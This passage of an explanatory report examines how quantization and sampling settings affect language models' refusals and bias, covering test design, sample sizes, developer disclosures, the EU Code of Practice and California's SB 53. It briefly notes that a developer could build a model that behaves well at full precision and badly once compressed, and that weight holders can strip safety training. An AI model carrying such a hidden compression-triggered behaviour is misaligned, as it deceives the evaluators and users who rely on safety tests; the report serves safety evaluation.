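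Ferrara's data support a slightly different conclusion, that there is good reason to test open-ended answers in any build, including the original. In *QuantiBias*, retesting refusals would have found nothing, but the independent judge found stereotypes in open-ended answers about equally often at each compressed precision. These results are weaker evidence that compression caused the stereotypes.

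Testing every configuration could take an impractical number of replies. Prasad and Pal needed about 322,000 to test nine models, and they didn't vary the system prompt, the KV cache or the serving software. Varying any of these would multiply that number.

### Accepting ordinary builds of strong models

As a rule of thumb, Prasad and Pal suggest that standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models, but that anyone who makes a safety claim about a higher temperature should report how stable the answers are over several samples. The only model that clearly failed at 4 bits in their tests was already the weakest before quantization, so on this view testers with limited time would do better to concentrate on weak models and unusual settings.

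The rule is well supported at 8 bits. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds changed significantly after correction for the number of tests. The closest to an exception was a Q8_0 build of Llama-3.2-3B, whose rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts was 2.8 percentage points lower than the original's.

Kaya also notes that someone who holds a model's weights can remove its safety training directly. A person who wants to misuse an open-weight model therefore has little need for a badly quantized copy. Refusals lost through quantization matter more for people who aren't trying to defeat the model, and for companies that serve a quantized build to the public.

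At 4 bits, it is hard to decide which models count as strongly aligned. A high refusal rate on blunt requests isn't enough, since Qwen-2.5-7B had one and still lost most of its refusals with a 4-bit KV cache. Prasad and Pal's rule doesn't cover cache rounding, but the example shows that a near-perfect score can be a poor predictor of how a model will behave after a change. The category of "standard" quantization is also imprecise, since Prasad and Pal's 4-bit results come from AWQ, and Kadadekar rejected four of five AWQ builds.

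The rule also assumes that nobody has tampered with the model. A developer can build a model to behave well at full precision and badly once compressed, so it matters whether the source is trustworthy.

### Screening builds by how they word refusals

Kadadekar's Refusal Template Stability Index is meant to decide which builds go on to a full safety test. It compares a quantized build's refusals with the original's on four features:

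- the share that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings
- their average length.

The index is

RTSI = Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is the size of the change in feature i, rescaled so that the smallest change across all builds is 0 and the largest is 1. The weight wᵢ is larger for features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. If the four weights were equal and the rescaled changes were 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the index would be 0.30. Kadadekar treats an index below 0.10 as low risk and 0.40 or more as high risk.

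The index rated 23 of the 45 quantized builds as low-risk, so using it would cut the number of full tests by about half. It flagged all ten builds listed earlier as hidden dangers or a near miss, but ten is a small sample, so the 95% interval for the share it would catch extends down to 72%.

Kadadekar also chose the features, weights and cut-offs using the same 45 builds. Recalculating the weights with each build left out in turn gave the same result, but the features and cut-offs stayed fixed, so this check can't rule out overfitting. Kadadekar says that other users should recalibrate the index on their own software, and that a low score doesn't certify a build as safe.

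A much simpler rule, testing every build in AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S or Q2_K format, would have worked about as well on these builds. It would have caught all ten and left 22 builds untested, one fewer than the index did. This rule was also chosen after seeing the results, so it may fail elsewhere, but it can be applied without collecting any replies from the model.

The index saves less work than it might seem to, because the tester must already have sent harmful requests to the build and collected its refusals. The main work left is careful labelling and testing other behaviour. Kadadekar reports that the change in refusal rate, used alone as a screen, caught only eight of the ten builds. This is odd, because those builds were listed partly for a large fall in refusal rate. The screen may have counted refusals differently or used an unsuitable cut-off.

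### What a sound comparison includes

Kaya's study is a good example of how to test one build against another. Both builds receive the same prompts, and the analysis compares their replies to each one. Everything else should stay fixed, including small details. For example, Kaya set a constant date in Llama's chat template so that runs on different days would start from the same text.

The tester also needs to know how much the labels change when nothing important has changed. Kaya used an 8-bit build to measure this. If the software samples its replies, a second run of the original model also works.

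If people will use the build at a temperature of 0.7, the test should use 0.7 too, with several replies per prompt. Larsen found that 14.3% of prompts had unstable labels over 20 replies. Replies to the same prompt tend to agree, so five replies to each of 100 prompts shouldn't be counted as 500 independent observations. The analysis should treat the prompt as the unit, for instance by averaging its replies. Kaya similarly groups the variants of each of SORRY-Bench's 120 questions when calculating the uncertainty.

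The test should also include harmless prompts, because testing only harmful requests can miss changes in how often a model refuses. Kaya's 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift on harmful requests, but its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak fell 8.6 percentage points from the original's 21.0%.

The tester should choose the prompts, the main measure and the largest acceptable shift before seeing any results. Otherwise the tester can easily pick whichever measure changed, or set the limit just above the observed shift.

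### How many prompts to use

The number of prompts needed depends on the smallest shift worth detecting and on the churn, which is the share of prompts whose label changes. Each prompt scores +1 if the new build complies where the original refused, −1 if it refuses where the original complied, and 0 if the label stays the same. The average score is the net shift, and its variance per prompt is the churn minus the square of the shift.

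Take a net shift of 5 points when 15% of labels flip. This means that 10% of prompts flip towards compliance and 5% towards refusal. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level, a tester needs

n = [1.96 √0.15 + 0.84 √(0.15 − 0.05²)]² / 0.05² ≈ 470 prompts

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The same formula gives these numbers for other cases:

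| Net shift to detect | 8% churn | 15% churn | 18% churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 470 | 560 |
| 3 points | 690 | 1,300 | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 1,570 | 2,940 | 3,530 |

Churn in Kaya's 4-bit builds ranged from 8.0% to 18.5%, so 15% is a reasonable assumption for prompts near the line between refusal and compliance. Churn is usually lower on blunt requests that a model nearly always refuses, so a test of those needs fewer prompts.

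Testing on too few prompts can mislead, as one of Kaya's checks shows. Kaya added the 4-bit build's rounding errors to a 16-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, so the copy should have behaved almost the same as the 4-bit build. On the first 150 prompts, the rate of harmful replies rose by 0.7 percentage points in the copy and 4.7 in the 4-bit build, which looked like a failure to reproduce the effect. On all 562 prompts, the rises were 4.8 and 6.2 points.

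### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose that in a test with only 100 prompts, ten labels flip towards compliance and five towards refusal. The compliance rate has risen by 5 points, but if flips in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time. The 90% interval for the shift runs from about −1 to +11 points, so the result is compatible with both no change and a serious loss of refusals, and a report should not conclude from it that the builds don't differ. If the true shift were 5 points and 15% of labels flipped, a test this small would miss the shift about three times in four.

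To show that two builds are equivalent, the tester has to rule out unacceptably large shifts. Kaya chose a margin of 5 points in either direction and called two builds equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift lay within that margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method tests the upper and lower limits separately, each at the 5% level.

In Kaya's forced-start results, the 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B were equivalent to their originals according to the judge model's labels, with intervals of −3.0 to +3.0 and −3.6 to +0.4 points respectively. The smaller set of human labels also showed no significant shift in either model, but its intervals were −9.1 to +10.7 and −10.8 to +0.3 points, so the human labels alone could not establish equivalence.

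With 15% churn, a tester needs about 510 prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, even if the true shift is zero. If the true shift is 2 points, the tester needs about 1,030, because the interval tends to lie closer to the 5-point limit.

A 5-point margin is also too wide for some purposes. If the original complies with 2% of harmful requests, a build that complies with almost 7% would pass. For requests about weapons, a tester might want a 1-point margin, which takes about 1,700 prompts to test with 2% churn and no true shift.

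Most audits don't attempt this kind of test. Kadadekar treats small percentage-point bands as practical tolerances and says anyone who needs a formal statement of equivalence should run a test for the specific build and measure. The lack of rejections among Q5_K_M builds is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove that those builds match their originals.

### What developers and testers report

Published safety results usually identify the model version, and sometimes the precision. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), part of an index of AI companies' safety practices, lists scores from a Stanford benchmark for eight companies' models. For three of them, it names an FP8 build:

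| Model tested | Average safety score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, FP8 | 0.71 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, FP8 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 235B, FP8 | 0.79 |

Someone who runs one of these FP8 builds can use its score fairly directly if the other settings match, but anyone running the 16-bit version has to extrapolate from the compressed build to the original, the reverse of the usual problem. The entry for DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can also download, doesn't state the numerical precision.

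The institute's companion table on tests for dangerous capabilities, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), covers different models for two of the same companies, GLM-4.6 for Z.ai and Qwen3-Max for Alibaba. Combining the two tables for either company would therefore mix results from different models. According to the companion table, the final rounds of safety evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the released version of the model.

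Other developers are less exact about how closely the tested configuration matches the released one. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that all its evaluations used a "near-final release checkpoint", a copy of the model saved shortly before release. xAI also adds a fixed system prompt about its safety policy to every API request and filters some inputs. These safeguards are part of the configuration, so a test without them would measure a different configuration.

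OpenAI's *GPT-Live* card describes a voice model that can pass difficult work to other models. It reports tests with that delegation switched on because customers use the model that way. These tests cover the wider system, which can matter as much as numerical precision.

Developers also sometimes rely openly on an earlier evaluation. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* covers two models that OpenAI fine-tuned from its open-weight gpt-oss models to classify content. OpenAI had already estimated the worst harm that releasing gpt-oss could lead to, and it decided that the estimate also applied to the new models because their training added no biological or cybersecurity data.

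That reasoning is sensible for dangerous knowledge, which a model is unlikely to gain from unrelated training. It would be much weaker for refusals, which can become less frequent after fine-tuning on harmless data, as Fraser and colleagues, among others, found. A developer may therefore be able to reuse a capability result when it can't reuse a refusal result.

OpenAI publishes new documents for many updated models. Its *Deployment safety* page lists addenda for GPT-6.1 Terra and for an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna, among others. But a change in numerical precision is not the same as a new model name, and the statements quoted above from xAI and OpenAI specify neither precision nor temperature. Most public comparisons of quantized builds with their originals come from researchers outside the companies that developed the models, such as Kaya and Kadadekar.

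### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. Providers can use a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, to show that they comply. Several rules in its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) are relevant to quantization and sampling settings, although the chapter doesn't mention either.

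The Code treats variants as versions of one model. Its risk assessment covers all the versions that together create the risk, including widely used ones, so it could include a popular 4-bit release. Providers must describe the versions they offer and how their risks differ. They must also compare test scores across versions and evaluation settings where the results bear on systemic risk.

The Code requires evaluations to match the model's expected use, for example in its access to software tools. Evaluators must also show that their results are representative of behaviour outside the test. The Code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from real use, and it lists disclosing the settings as one example of good practice. A provider that followed these suggestions closely would report precision and temperature, but the text allows providers to omit them.

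If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier case for accepting the risk, it must complete a new assessment before offering the changed version. Examples of such changes include further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use. The provider has to judge whether quantization changes the model's behaviour enough to require a new assessment, which is hard to do without comparing the quantized model with the original.

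The Code also lets a provider rely partly on an assessment of another model, which it calls a safe reference model. The reference must normally have passed a full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and the provider must know enough about how it works. The new model then qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
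2. Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin.
3. No known difference, including in safety measures, would foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

A model that qualifies is exempt from several requirements, including the need for independent outside evaluators. The benchmark condition makes sense for dangerous capabilities, where a lower score means less risk. But an ordinary quantized build would usually pass it even if the build refused many fewer harmful requests than the original, because compression tends to lower capability scores slightly. The condition about safety measures would have to catch that problem, but it covers only differences the provider knows about.

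Many quantized builds come from third parties, to whom the EU rules hardly apply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Quantization uses far less, and can take under half an hour for a 7-billion-parameter model. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later changes always remain part of the same model's lifecycle, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The developer's duties therefore cover its own 4-bit release, even though a hobbyist who released an identical file would take on no such duties.

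### California's SB 53

California's frontier model law, signed in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). The report must cover basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The required items don't include numerical precision or sampling settings.

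The law doesn't define a substantial modification either. Large developers have to explain in a published framework how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company could decide that quantization never counts as a substantial modification, but it would have to apply its published criteria consistently. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

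SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each training token, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about two quadrillion tokens to reach that threshold, far more than anyone trains on. The law therefore does not cover the small open-weight models in most quantization audits. Its definition of catastrophic risk also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident, so most lost refusals and stereotyped answers would not qualify, even in a frontier model.

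### Ferrara's proposals for regulators

Ferrara cites the AI Act and SB 53 as examples of rules that depend on model evaluations, and proposes that evaluators record the precision and configuration they tested. This would take little effort and let users see whether a result applies to their build.

One argument for it includes a mistaken claim from Ferrara's article, that labels such as "4-bit" understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. The measurements in *QuantiBias* show that the labels overstated compression by 11% to 40%. The range of 3 to 14 roughly matches how many times smaller the compressed files are than the 16-bit originals.

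The proposal doesn't depend on that figure, but precision alone wouldn't be enough information, since Kaya's builds with equal bits per weight behaved differently. *QuantiBias* adds that two identical files can run at different precisions, because the serving software decides how to do the arithmetic. A useful record would identify the exact file and give the cache precision, sampling settings, chat template, system prompt and serving software.

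Ferrara also wants evaluations to include long, open-ended answers in more than one language. The case for open-ended answers is strong because the multiple-choice test in *QuantiBias* missed the stereotypes. These stereotypes appeared in all eight languages, including English, so an English test could have revealed that the problem existed, although Ferrara argues that English-only tests would miss most of it.

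Refusals are a better reason to test other languages. In the study of critical-weight protection, Llama-3.1-8B was far less safe in Korean than in English, even at full precision. An English result therefore can't be relied on for Korean users of the same model, and even less for Korean users of a quantized copy.

Ferrara advises regulators not to prescribe a particular remedy. Having the model reason before answering roughly halved the rate of stereotypes in Qwen but made no difference in Gemma, so a developer that adopted this remedy would still have to test whether it worked.
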